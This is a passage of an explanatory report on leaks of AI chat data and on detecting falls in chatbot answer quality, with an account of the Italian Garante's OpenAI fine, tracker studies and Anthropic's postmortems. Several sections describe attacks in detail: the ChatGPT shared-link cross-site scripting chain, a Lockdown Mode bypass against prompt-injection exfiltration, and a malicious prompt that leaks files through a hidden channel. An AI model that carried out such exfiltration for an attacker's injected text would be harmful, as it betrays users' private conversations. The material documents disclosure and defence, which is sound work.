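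The Garante rejected this defence. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so in the Garante's view the company had to notify the authority of every member state with affected users. The leak might have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy.

On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but only €320,000, about 2%, was for failing to report the leak. Another €9 million was for violations involving training data, transparency and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not carrying out the information campaign as ordered. The Garante rated the reporting failure low in gravity because few Italians were involved, the data was ordinary and OpenAI had acted quickly. The final order cites Article 32 of the GDPR, which concerns security, but in its reasoning the Garante found a violation of Article 33, the duty to report. The fine is therefore weak evidence that the regulator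 judged OpenAI's security inadequate.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, considering only whether the Garante had the power to decide the case. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's regulator normally leads on cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on February 15, 2024, almost nine months before the Garante issued the fine.

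The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, such as the missed report. The court accepted that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but held that any case still awaiting a final decision had to move to Ireland. Otherwise, a court would have to determine what kind of violation had occurred before it could tell which regulator had jurisdiction. The court decided the case on this ground and did not consider OpenAI's nine others, including its challenge to the finding on the leak.

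PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court's full reasoning became public on May 28, 2026. The Garante has "temporarily removed" its decision from its website. As of November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed no appeal or other step after the annulment.

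OpenAI therefore owes no Italian fine over the leak, but no court has ruled that it handled the report correctly. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the open questions. That regulator has known about the leak since March 23, 2023, and received further answers from OpenAI that April.

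## Finding exposed chats: shared links, open storage and trackers

The 2023 cache leak was an accident. Private chats can also get out when an attacker exploits a flaw in an app's web page, when a company leaves its storage open to the internet, or when an app sends data to other companies as part of its normal operation. Outsiders can often prove these exposures because much of the evidence is in the web page or on the open internet rather than in the company's private logs.

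### The ChatGPT shared-link flaw

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation and send other people a link to it. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter found that such a link could give an attacker access to the account of whoever opened it. Goyal (2026) reports in *Do the Math* that if the person was signed in, the attacker's code could list their conversations, open private ones and send the text to an outside server.

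Security engineers call this kind of flaw cross-site scripting. The attacker runs code inside a page that the browser trusts, and the company's servers then treat the code's requests as the user's own. The ownership check that OpenAI added after the 2023 leak would not have helped, because the code requested the victim's data from the victim's own session.

OpenAI had planned for untrusted code. ChatGPT can turn code in a chat into a web page, called a preview. The preview runs in a frame (a page within the page) at a different web address. Browsers stop such a frame from reading the page around it, and that protection worked. But frames can still send each other messages, which Goyal compares to a mail slot. Accepting these messages is safe only if the receiver checks who sent them.

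The attacker's conversation also contained an interactive graph. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded a maths library called MathLive into the main, signed-in page. MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard from any sender and allowed them to contain HTML, the language of web pages. The preview could therefore send content into the main page, even though it could not read that page. Several defences should have stopped the attack.

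| Defence | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frame for previews | Keeps untrusted code from reading the signed-in page | Worked, but the code could still send messages |
| Sender check | Rejects messages from untrusted frames | MathLive did not check the sender of this type of message |
| Cleaning of incoming HTML | Removes anything that could run code | MathLive inserted the HTML unchanged |
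| Limits on new frames | Deny an inserted frame the identity of the main page | The inserted frame had no limits, so the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT |
| List of approved script sources | Blocks code from anywhere else | Blocked code written directly into the page, but approved an outside site whose replies could carry the attacker's code |

The last row matters least for the repair. Removing the outside site from the list would still have let untrusted previews put HTML into the main page (The Hacker News, *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session*, 2026).

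The danger of such a flaw depends partly on how much the victim has to do. Parameter's first working version of the attack required the victim to connect or use an app that the researchers controlled, which few people would do for a stranger. The most reliable version of the final attack required the victim only to open a link and click "Preview". In another version, the preview opened by itself, which the researchers reproduced three times in a separate account.

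According to KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026), a German article written with AI assistance, Parameter found the path on October 13 and reported it to OpenAI on October 18. On October 21, OpenAI reproduced the attack and raised its severity from P2 to P1, the most serious category. It made partial repairs over the next two days, finished on October 26 and paid a $5,000 reward. Parameter published its account two days later.

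Eight days is quick for a repair, since researchers commonly give companies 90 days before publishing. Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and did not report any real-world use. Someone else could have used it earlier, but only OpenAI could check this, by looking at its logs.

To prevent this kind of flaw, KIberblick advises developers to check the sender of every message, run previews in a restricted frame at a separate address, and never approve a script source that returns code chosen by the requester. The checks must also cover outside libraries, since ChatGPT's unchecked listener came from one. Users did not need to install anything, but InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) passes on advice to open unfamiliar shared links in a private browser tab without signing in. This would have prevented the attack, because there would have been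 no signed-in session to take over.

### The Lockdown Mode flaw

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing connections. It is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Those instructions might cause the model to send the user's data to the attacker, and Lockdown Mode is meant to block that transfer.

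The security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). ChatGPT stopped previews from opening new windows directly, but the underlying permissions still let them do so indirectly. The new window didn't have the preview's restrictions and could send out chat data or show a fake ChatGPT update. In the desktop app, this could steal chat data without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, and the details became public on November 5.

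This flaw and the shared-link flaw both involved previews, but Check Point describes them as different vulnerabilities. OpenAI repaired the first flaw 25 days before Parameter found the second. The second depended on a listener in the main page, so OpenAI could have missed it even after carefully reviewing what previews were permitted to do.

Check Point Research reported other leaks from ChatGPT in 2026. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published in March, describes how a single malicious prompt could make the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code send out messages and uploaded files. In September, Check Point described a covert channel between different users' accounts.

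A run of published flaws is hard to interpret. ChatGPT's popularity attracts researchers, and security companies gain publicity from breaking it, so a little-known app with worse security could easily have fewer published flaws. The type of flaw is more informative than the number. In the Lockdown Mode case, for example, a protection against misuse of the model failed because of ordinary web permissions.

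### What a bug bounty pays for

In March 2023, days after the cache leak, two researchers reported ways to take over ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time, meaning a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws privately, and SecurityWeek reports that neither researcher received a reward. One of them found that a forged link could make a cache store a victim's conversation titles. The same researcher then bypassed OpenAI's patch for the original takeover flaw and helped the company fix the rest.

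Simon Willison called the $5,000 paid for the shared-link flaw "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious" in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026). The payment looks low beside the $100,000 that OpenAI had offered since March 2025 for exceptional critical findings, but some other serious reports have earned less. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report of one user's data leaking to another, which was also rated P1 and earned $2,000.

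The reward was small, but OpenAI fixed the flaw quickly, which suggests that it took the problem seriously. In the long run, though, low rewards could lead skilled researchers to choose other targets or sell what they find to people who would exploit it.

Uzonyi's case also raises the problem of telling leaked data from data the model made up. A language model can invent a convincing medical record or business report, especially if its input was empty or cut off. Someone who sees what looks like private data in a reply should check whether the people and figures are real. Even if they are, the details might have come from public text in the model's training data. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, lists this report as accepted and fixed, which is evidence of a real fault but doesn't confirm every part of the reporter's account.

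OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* covers risks that fall outside conventional security flaws. Prompt injection qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent and the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. The threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would still be useful to an attacker who could reach thousands of people.

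### Storage left open to the internet

If anyone who finds the address of a company's files can read them, an attacker doesn't need to exploit a chain of flaws. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left a cloud storage container open in this way. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 logs of AI chats that contained personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports that the container also held business documents. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher total.

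The chat logs were less than 1% of the files, so the headline number is a poor measure of how many conversations were at risk. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access, but showing that nobody else opened the files would require complete access records for the whole time the container was open.

302.ai resells access to other companies' models and does not develop frontier models itself. A reseller can store conversations insecurely even if the model's developer is careful, so the exposure is evidence about 302.ai's security but provides almost none about the security of the companies whose models it sells.

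A larger case from January 2026 also involved an intermediary, Chat & Ask AI, a "wrapper" app that passes users' messages to models made by others. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher known as Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He analysed a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users. The files included complete chat histories and the name each user had given the chatbot. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that users of other apps from the same developer, Codeway, were also exposed.

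The app used Firebase, a Google service that gives developers a ready-made database and login system. The developer has to write rules for who may read each record. Malwarebytes explains that a common mistake is to leave the rules public, so anyone can read everything. 404 Media describes a subtler problem, where the database requires a login but anyone can easily get one. A rule that admits all signed-in users then protects almost nothing. The safe rule checks that the user owns the record, like the check OpenAI added in 2023.

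The mistake is so uniform that a program can search for it. Harry built a scanner and found the same weakness in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. It is unclear how he chose the 200, so the result can't be generalized to all apps. He alerted Codeway on January 20, and the company reportedly fixed the problem in all its apps within hours. The quick fix suggests that Codeway could have prevented the exposure just as easily by trying to read the database from an account that should have had no access.

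Model developers can make this mistake too. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of leading open models, had left open a database containing users' chat history.

Scanning cannot find storage that is closed to the public but open to dishonest staff or intruders. Researchers can instead plant canary tokens, fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake login credentials. Outsiders visited the addresses and tried the credentials, according to a newsletter summary of the work, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

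A visit to a planted address may just be an automated security scan following a link. Someone who tries the planted credentials is much more likely to be looking for access. If each service receives different secrets, the one that surfaces also shows which service the leak came from, though not whether an intruder, an employee or a supplier took it. Dragos reported signs of several causes, including compromised providers and unauthorised access by companies that sell computing through marketplaces for AI models.

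### Trackers that read chat titles

An app can expose chats without anyone breaking into it. Many websites include trackers, pieces of code from other companies that measure visits or help target advertising. A tracker typically reports the title and address of each page a person views. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot usually writes a short title for each conversation and often uses it as the page title, so a tracker on that page reports what the user asked about.

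In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. Between May 6 and 20, 2026, they examined 42 chat platforms, 25 general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They created accounts, accepted any tracking consent requests, and typed prompts by hand. On the general-purpose platforms, they asked about the weather in a city and then, in a new chat, for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. They asked the specialised platforms more sensitive questions, on subjects such as anxiety and immigration status. A modified browser recorded everything the page sent out, and the researchers searched the data for their prompts and the resulting chat titles.

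Researchers found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. The totals count iAsk's ordinary and "companion" modes as two platforms.

| Type of platform | Tested | Sent titles | Sent whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education, health and law | 17 | 8 | 5 |

To learn what triggered the leaks, the researchers repeated the test on nine general-purpose platforms with a browser that logs what each page's code does. Six leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt, so an audit that sent only one prompt would have missed the other three. All nine leaked when the user switched to an earlier conversation, because the trackers treated this as a new page visit.

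Trackers received whole prompts in other ways. You.com put the user's prompt in the page's address, which trackers collect by default, and sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it each time. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft's Clarity tool captured the prompt from the text box. Clarity records what people see and do on a page, including conversations on a chat page, so that designers can replay their visits.

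The companies running the trackers could often connect a chat to a person. On 15 of the 21 platforms, a single company received both the conversation's title or prompt and the user's email address. Some platforms sent only a hash of the address, which is a scrambled code. This gives little protection against a company that already has the address, because it can compute the same hash and compare the two. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email in the same request to Meta and to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

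ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, so neither company received both in the test. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sent titles to Google. ChatGPT and Grok had both removed the trackers before the second round of testing. DeepSeek and Kimi, both chatbots from Chinese model developers, also sent titles and email addresses. Chatbots from better-known developers therefore sent user data to trackers too, but of the four general-purpose platforms that leaked whole prompts, only Kimi belongs to a major model developer.

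The study established what data the platforms sent, but not what the recipients did with it. It tested free web versions from one location in the United States, with tracking accepted. Its peer reviewers were concerned that it relied on few sessions. The text also mentions legal chatbots sending prompts about immigration status, but the paper's list of leaks includes only titles and email addresses for the legal platforms.

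An earlier study, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), supports the general finding. It tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that 17 shared some information with at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or an identifier for it. This does not reveal the text, but anyone with the right address can read the chat if the user has made it public. Three sent parts of both the prompt and the reply to Clarity.

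The two studies disagree about some platforms. Jazlan and colleagues found that SeaArt was one of three platforms sending text to Clarity, but Bekos and colleagues tested SeaArt and do not list it as leaking. Jazlan and colleagues also found that the customer-support company Intercom received Claude's page titles, including a keyword from the prompt, but Claude is missing from the later list too. The sites may have changed between the tests, or the later study may have missed some leaks. Jazlan and colleagues unpacked compressed data before searching it, and Bekos and colleagues do not describe doing so.

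A product can also be missing from the list because its developer owns the tracker. Gemini sent page titles to Google Analytics, but both studies treat a transfer within one company as internal.

This exposure was by design in the sense that every part worked as built, but the platforms probably did not intend it. Bekos and colleagues conclude that the trackers picked up conversations inadvertently, through settings meant for ordinary websites. Several platforms said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their pages were collecting chat titles. A company that writes such a notice without checking what its pages send cannot know whether the notice is true.

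These leaks can be simple to fix. A platform can give every chat page the same neutral title, keep prompts out of page addresses, and remove trackers from pages that display conversations. TheLawGPT fixed its leak by changing one tracker's settings after the researchers reported it. Six other platforms acknowledged the report or passed it to their staff. Users can block trackers in their browsers, and Jazlan and colleagues found that chatbots' private modes substantially reduced tracking.

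### Shared chats in search engines

A shared link can also reach far more people than its owner expected. The address of a shared chat is usually too long to guess, but a search engine can find it if someone posts it on a public page. The chat can then appear in search results unless its page is marked to be left out.

In July 2025, people found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. Some included names or details of the users' health and work. The users had created a link and ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The box was unticked by default and had a note below it, in smaller text, that the chat could appear in web searches. On July 31, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was withdrawing the option because it made accidental sharing too easy, and that it was working to remove the chats from search results.

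The dialog was part of the problem. It did disclose that the chat could become searchable, and this happened only after the user made two deliberate choices. But the explanation was easy to skip, and someone sending a chat to a friend could have taken "discoverable" to mean that the friend could open it. Users also had to decide whether to make the chat public in the middle of a routine task. A clearer dialog would have mentioned search engines in the label itself and shown users what strangers would see.

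Grok's sharing design was worse because it did not warn users that pressing the share button created a page search engines could index. Even careful users therefore could not have consented to this. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations.

The problem returned in 2026 with Claude. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) reports that public links to Claude chats appeared in search results in July, exposing résumés, cryptocurrency wallet details and API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach online services). The users had made these chats public, so this was not a breach of Claude's access controls. Still, after the events of 2025, a developer could have expected some people to share a link without wanting the chat to be searchable.

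Developers can keep shared chats out of search results with a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list a page. Many sites instead use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines not to visit certain pages, but a search engine may still list an address it has found elsewhere. Blocking a page in robots.txt also keeps the search engine from reading any noindex instruction on it.

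Users can check for exposed chats by searching the web for a distinctive phrase from a conversation, though an empty result does not prove that the page is private. The list of shared links in ChatGPT's data settings is more reliable, and users can delete old links there. Deleting a link disables the original page but does not remove copies that other people or web archives have already saved.

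## Detecting a fall in answer quality caused by the product

A fall in answer quality is much harder to prove than a leak of private chats, which anyone can confirm by finding the chats with a search engine. The reply still arrives on time and reads fluently, and the user has no copy of the better answer the app would have given a week earlier. Anthropic published postmortems of such falls in September 2025 and April 2026. These are the company's own accounts, which outsiders can only partly check, but they are detailed enough to show which tests failed and why.

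### Why no error appears

Companies usually monitor a service by counting requests that fail or take too long, so the monitoring software records a bad answer as a success if it arrives on time. Status pages can add to the confusion by using "degraded performance", which sounds like worse answers, to describe other problems. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from November 27, concerned requests that returned errors, which users could see.

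Users can't conclude much from a few bad answers. Language models normally choose at random among likely tokens, so the same question can get a good answer and then a poor one. Some variation remains even with the randomness turned off. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, explain that computers round off their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. As a result, the same model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests that the machine processes in the same batch.

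A fault can also go undetected because a capable model works around it. If a coding agent makes a mistake because of a faulty setting and then corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program records a pass, even though a user would have had to wait for the correction.

### The three faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first fault to August 5. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window, and some shorter requests went to those servers by mistake. This initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its machines made the error more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

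About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a small error rate affects many users when each sends a lot of messages. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The chances were not independent, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people had one bad answer after another while others had none. The fault was rare for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A developer using Google's service could therefore have sincerely disagreed with a Claude Code user who complained of bad answers.

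The postmortem does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a thread of comments on it, Kellogg (2025) guessed that those servers ran a differently trained version of the model.

On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes caused the servers to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. This was the easiest of the three faults to test for, because a program can flag Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

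The remaining fault was in the software that selects each token from the most likely candidates. On the TPU servers, it found those candidates with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, where they would rarely matter. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

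A workaround added in December 2024 had hidden this flaw. Anthropic's engineers wrote it after noticing that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the randomness was off. They later traced that problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. On August 26, 2025, they released code that corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed the flaw in the approximate method, which was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

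The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

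The public learned of these faults in stages. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, acknowledged two faults on September 9 and put the misrouting at "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The figures of 16% and 30% appeared in the postmortem on September 17. A Claude Code user who read only the earlier notice would have badly underestimated the chance of having been affected, though "a small percentage" may well be right as an average over the month. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had previously reported a fault lasting 56.5 hours in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This was probably the stray-character fault, since the postmortem's dates for those two models fit that duration.

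### Why the tests of 2025 missed them

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and engineers checked some answers by hand. The company then used a staged release, giving the change first to a small "canary" group of users so that faults would show before everyone had it. A staged release helps only if the company measures something that the fault affects. The routing error was in effect an accidental staged release. It affected under 1% of requests for more than three weeks, and none of Anthropic's measurements led the company to the fault before the change on August 29 made things worse.

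Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the bad answers people were describing. Loosening the rules would make faults easier to find but expose more private chats to staff. Anthropic promised instead to build better tools for investigating the examples users choose to send.

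The company also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the routing change, but engineers didn't immediately see the link. A dated list of every change next to a daily count of complaints would at least have given them a possible cause to investigate.

InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He noted that the published test for the compiler fault only printed its results, and that Anthropic's main remedy was more evaluations. Hearn had seen only the code in the postmortem and could not know what other tests Anthropic had. But exact checks can find some of these faults with far fewer samples than it takes to judge whether answers have become slightly worse. A single failure is enough to show that a short request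 has reached a long-context server or that the most likely token is missing from the list. An exact check might still have missed the compiler fault unless it ran on the real servers, because the fault came and went depending on the batch size.

Engineers at rival companies were more sympathetic. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wrote that keeping a model's answers equivalent across three hardware platforms is much harder than serving it on one, and wondered whether the flexibility was worth the drawbacks for users. A fault can appear on one platform but not the other two, so every change needs testing on all three.

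### How many tasks a test needs

Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Such an evaluation gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it passes. If the true pass rate is 70% and there are 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by 4 or 5 points, so two runs of an unchanged product can easily score 66% and 73%. A real fall of three points could not be told apart from this variation.

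To plan a better test, engineers choose how often they will accept a false alarm and how often they want to catch a real fall. The usual choices are a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version gets its own set of independent tasks, the number of tasks per version is approximately

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the pass rate and d is the fall to detect. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.70 and d = 0.03, this gives 2 × 0.21 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,660 tasks per version. The formula uses the 70% pass rate to estimate the noise in both versions. Using 67% for the worse version raises the number to about 3,760 tasks.

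Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a fall in quality. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't show which version is better, so only the tasks whose result changes, called flips, matter. Kübler and colleagues base their method on this idea, which goes back to a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
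|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 635 | 65 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 265 |

The pass rate has fallen from 70% to 67%, and the fall is almost certainly real. Of the 100 tasks whose results changed, 65 went from passing to failing. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A fair coin lands heads at least 65 times in 100 tosses less than 0.2% of the time. The same three-point gap would be unremarkable if the results came from two separate sets of tasks.

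For paired tests, the formula becomes n = f × 7.84 ÷ d², where f is the share of tasks whose result flips between versions. If 10% flip, detecting a three-point fall takes about 870 tasks. If a task's results under the two versions were independent, 42% would flip at this pass rate, and the test would again need 3,660 tasks. Pairing therefore reduces the number of tasks needed only if results are fairly consistent from one run to the next.

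*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how consistent coding agents' results are. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on real software repairs, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, 13% of results typically switched between pass and fail on a rerun. The table below uses that figure and a 70% pass rate.

| Fall to detect | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks for both versions |
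|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 100 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 410 |
| 3 points | 3,660 | 1,130 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 10,200 |

Liu and Han's own estimate is close to this. They calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. A test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as their number. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026), one model tried a coding exercise and ten maths problems at low, medium and high effort, three times each. All 18 runs got full marks, so the only visible difference was speed. Saxton warns that the result is not evidence about long, hard work. A company that tested a lower effort setting on tasks this easy would conclude that it made the product faster without making its answers worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks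 that are unlikely to flip, and found a way to cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative tasks.

Different test conditions can also produce a false difference in scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that test machine configuration alone can shift coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Both versions therefore need to run on the same machines with the same time and memory limits.

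An average over all requests can hide a serious fault that affects only a few. Suppose a misrouted request was ten percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.08 points, and detecting that would take about five million independent tasks per version. If 16% were misrouted, it would still take almost 13,000. If engineers instead compared requests by the server that answered them, about 330 from each group would be enough. The same applies to faults limited to one device, one app version or one type of session.

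### The three changes of spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 had a different origin. Anthropic traced them to three changes in the product layer.

| Change | In effect | Result of tests before release | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly less intelligence, much less waiting | User complaints |
| Clearing of earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found | User complaints, then more than a week of investigation |
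| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 to 20 | No regression found | A 3% drop on one of a broader set of evaluations |

Before Anthropic reversed the lower default effort setting, it added a startup notice and made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. People tend to keep a default whether or not it suits them, so the complaints were better evidence of what they wanted than the usage figures were.

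The fault that discarded reasoning began as an attempt to reduce processing. Claude Code caches the model's input so that the next request takes less time and computation. After a long pause, the cached copy expires and the server has to process the whole input again. Clearing old reasoning at that point shortens the input without wasting a cached copy. Because of the bug, every later request in the session also included an instruction for the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current task disappeared.

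Removing the reasoning each time also changed the input, so it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Complaints about limits and forgetfulness may therefore have come from the same bug.

The change had passed reviews by people and by AI, as well as unit tests and tests of the whole program. Anthropic's staff had also used the product themselves. Several circumstances helped the bug get through:

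- It appeared only in sessions that someone had left for an hour and then resumed, which a short automated test never does.
- It depended on how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer looking at one of them could miss it.
- An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce.
- A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

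Extra benchmark tasks would have helped only if some of them included an hour's pause. An exact test would have taken much less effort. It could move the program's clock forward an hour, send two messages, and confirm that the reasoning from the first was still there when the model received the second.

Anthropic added the length limit while preparing for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests showed no harm. While investigating the other complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time (a method called ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

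Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks in that evaluation, or say whether 3% meant three percentage points. A single bad result among many evaluations is also weak evidence. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless change would trigger at least one alarm about 64% of the time. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Reversing the change was sensible in any case, because worse code could harm users far more than a few extra words would.

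### The back-test of AI code review

After finding the reasoning bug, Anthropic had its AI code reviewer check the faulty code changes again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. In response, Anthropic gave the reviewer access to more repositories.

This is a back-test, a trial of a new method on an old problem with a known answer. It suggests that a stronger model with enough context can catch a bug that several other checks missed. But it involved only one bug, and a reviewer that finds one such bug in five would pass that test 20% of the time. Anthropic also did not publish how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on harmless changes. If there are many, engineers may start to ignore the true warnings. A better back-test would mix dozens of past bugs with harmless changes and count the bugs caught and the false alarms.

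Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, six days after fixing the bug. It was already adjusting Claude Code for the model some weeks before the release, so it had access by then, but Anthropic does not say in its postmortem whether the model could have reviewed the change in March.

AI review has improved since then. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI to search for compiler bugs, the type that caused the dropped tokens in 2025. The article's subtitle mentions spending $10,000 in an afternoon. Lebar, who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, reported in an update a few days later that a newer model, Opus 4.8, was much better at filtering out minor bugs when used with a new mode in Claude Code. The combination may have cut the cost of finding each serious bug to a fifth, though Lebar gives that figure "very large error bars".

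### The promised repairs

In 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Testing on those systems addresses the routing error, because a test on a separate machine never passes through the faulty router.

The promises of April 2026 concern how Anthropic changes the product:

- More staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
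- Every change to the standing instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with ablations to find the effect of each line.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will go through a waiting period with more evaluations and a gradual release.

Testing each model separately is worthwhile because the same harness can help one model and hurt another. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed Claude Code and a minimal harness by 8 to 9 points when all three ran the model Qwen3.8-27B. But when running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the harder tasks, OpenCode led the minimal harness by 14 points. A company that tested a change on one model and released it for all of them could easily miss a regression in the others.

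Frequent releases make evaluation harder. According to research that Liu and Han cite, popular coding harnesses ship more than two releases a day. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about every ten days. Repeating a suspicious test on fresh tasks would remove most of these. Comparing each release with one from several months earlier would also help detect gradual declines. Twenty releases that each lower the score by a quarter of a point add up to a five-point drop, even though each would pass a comparison with the release before it.

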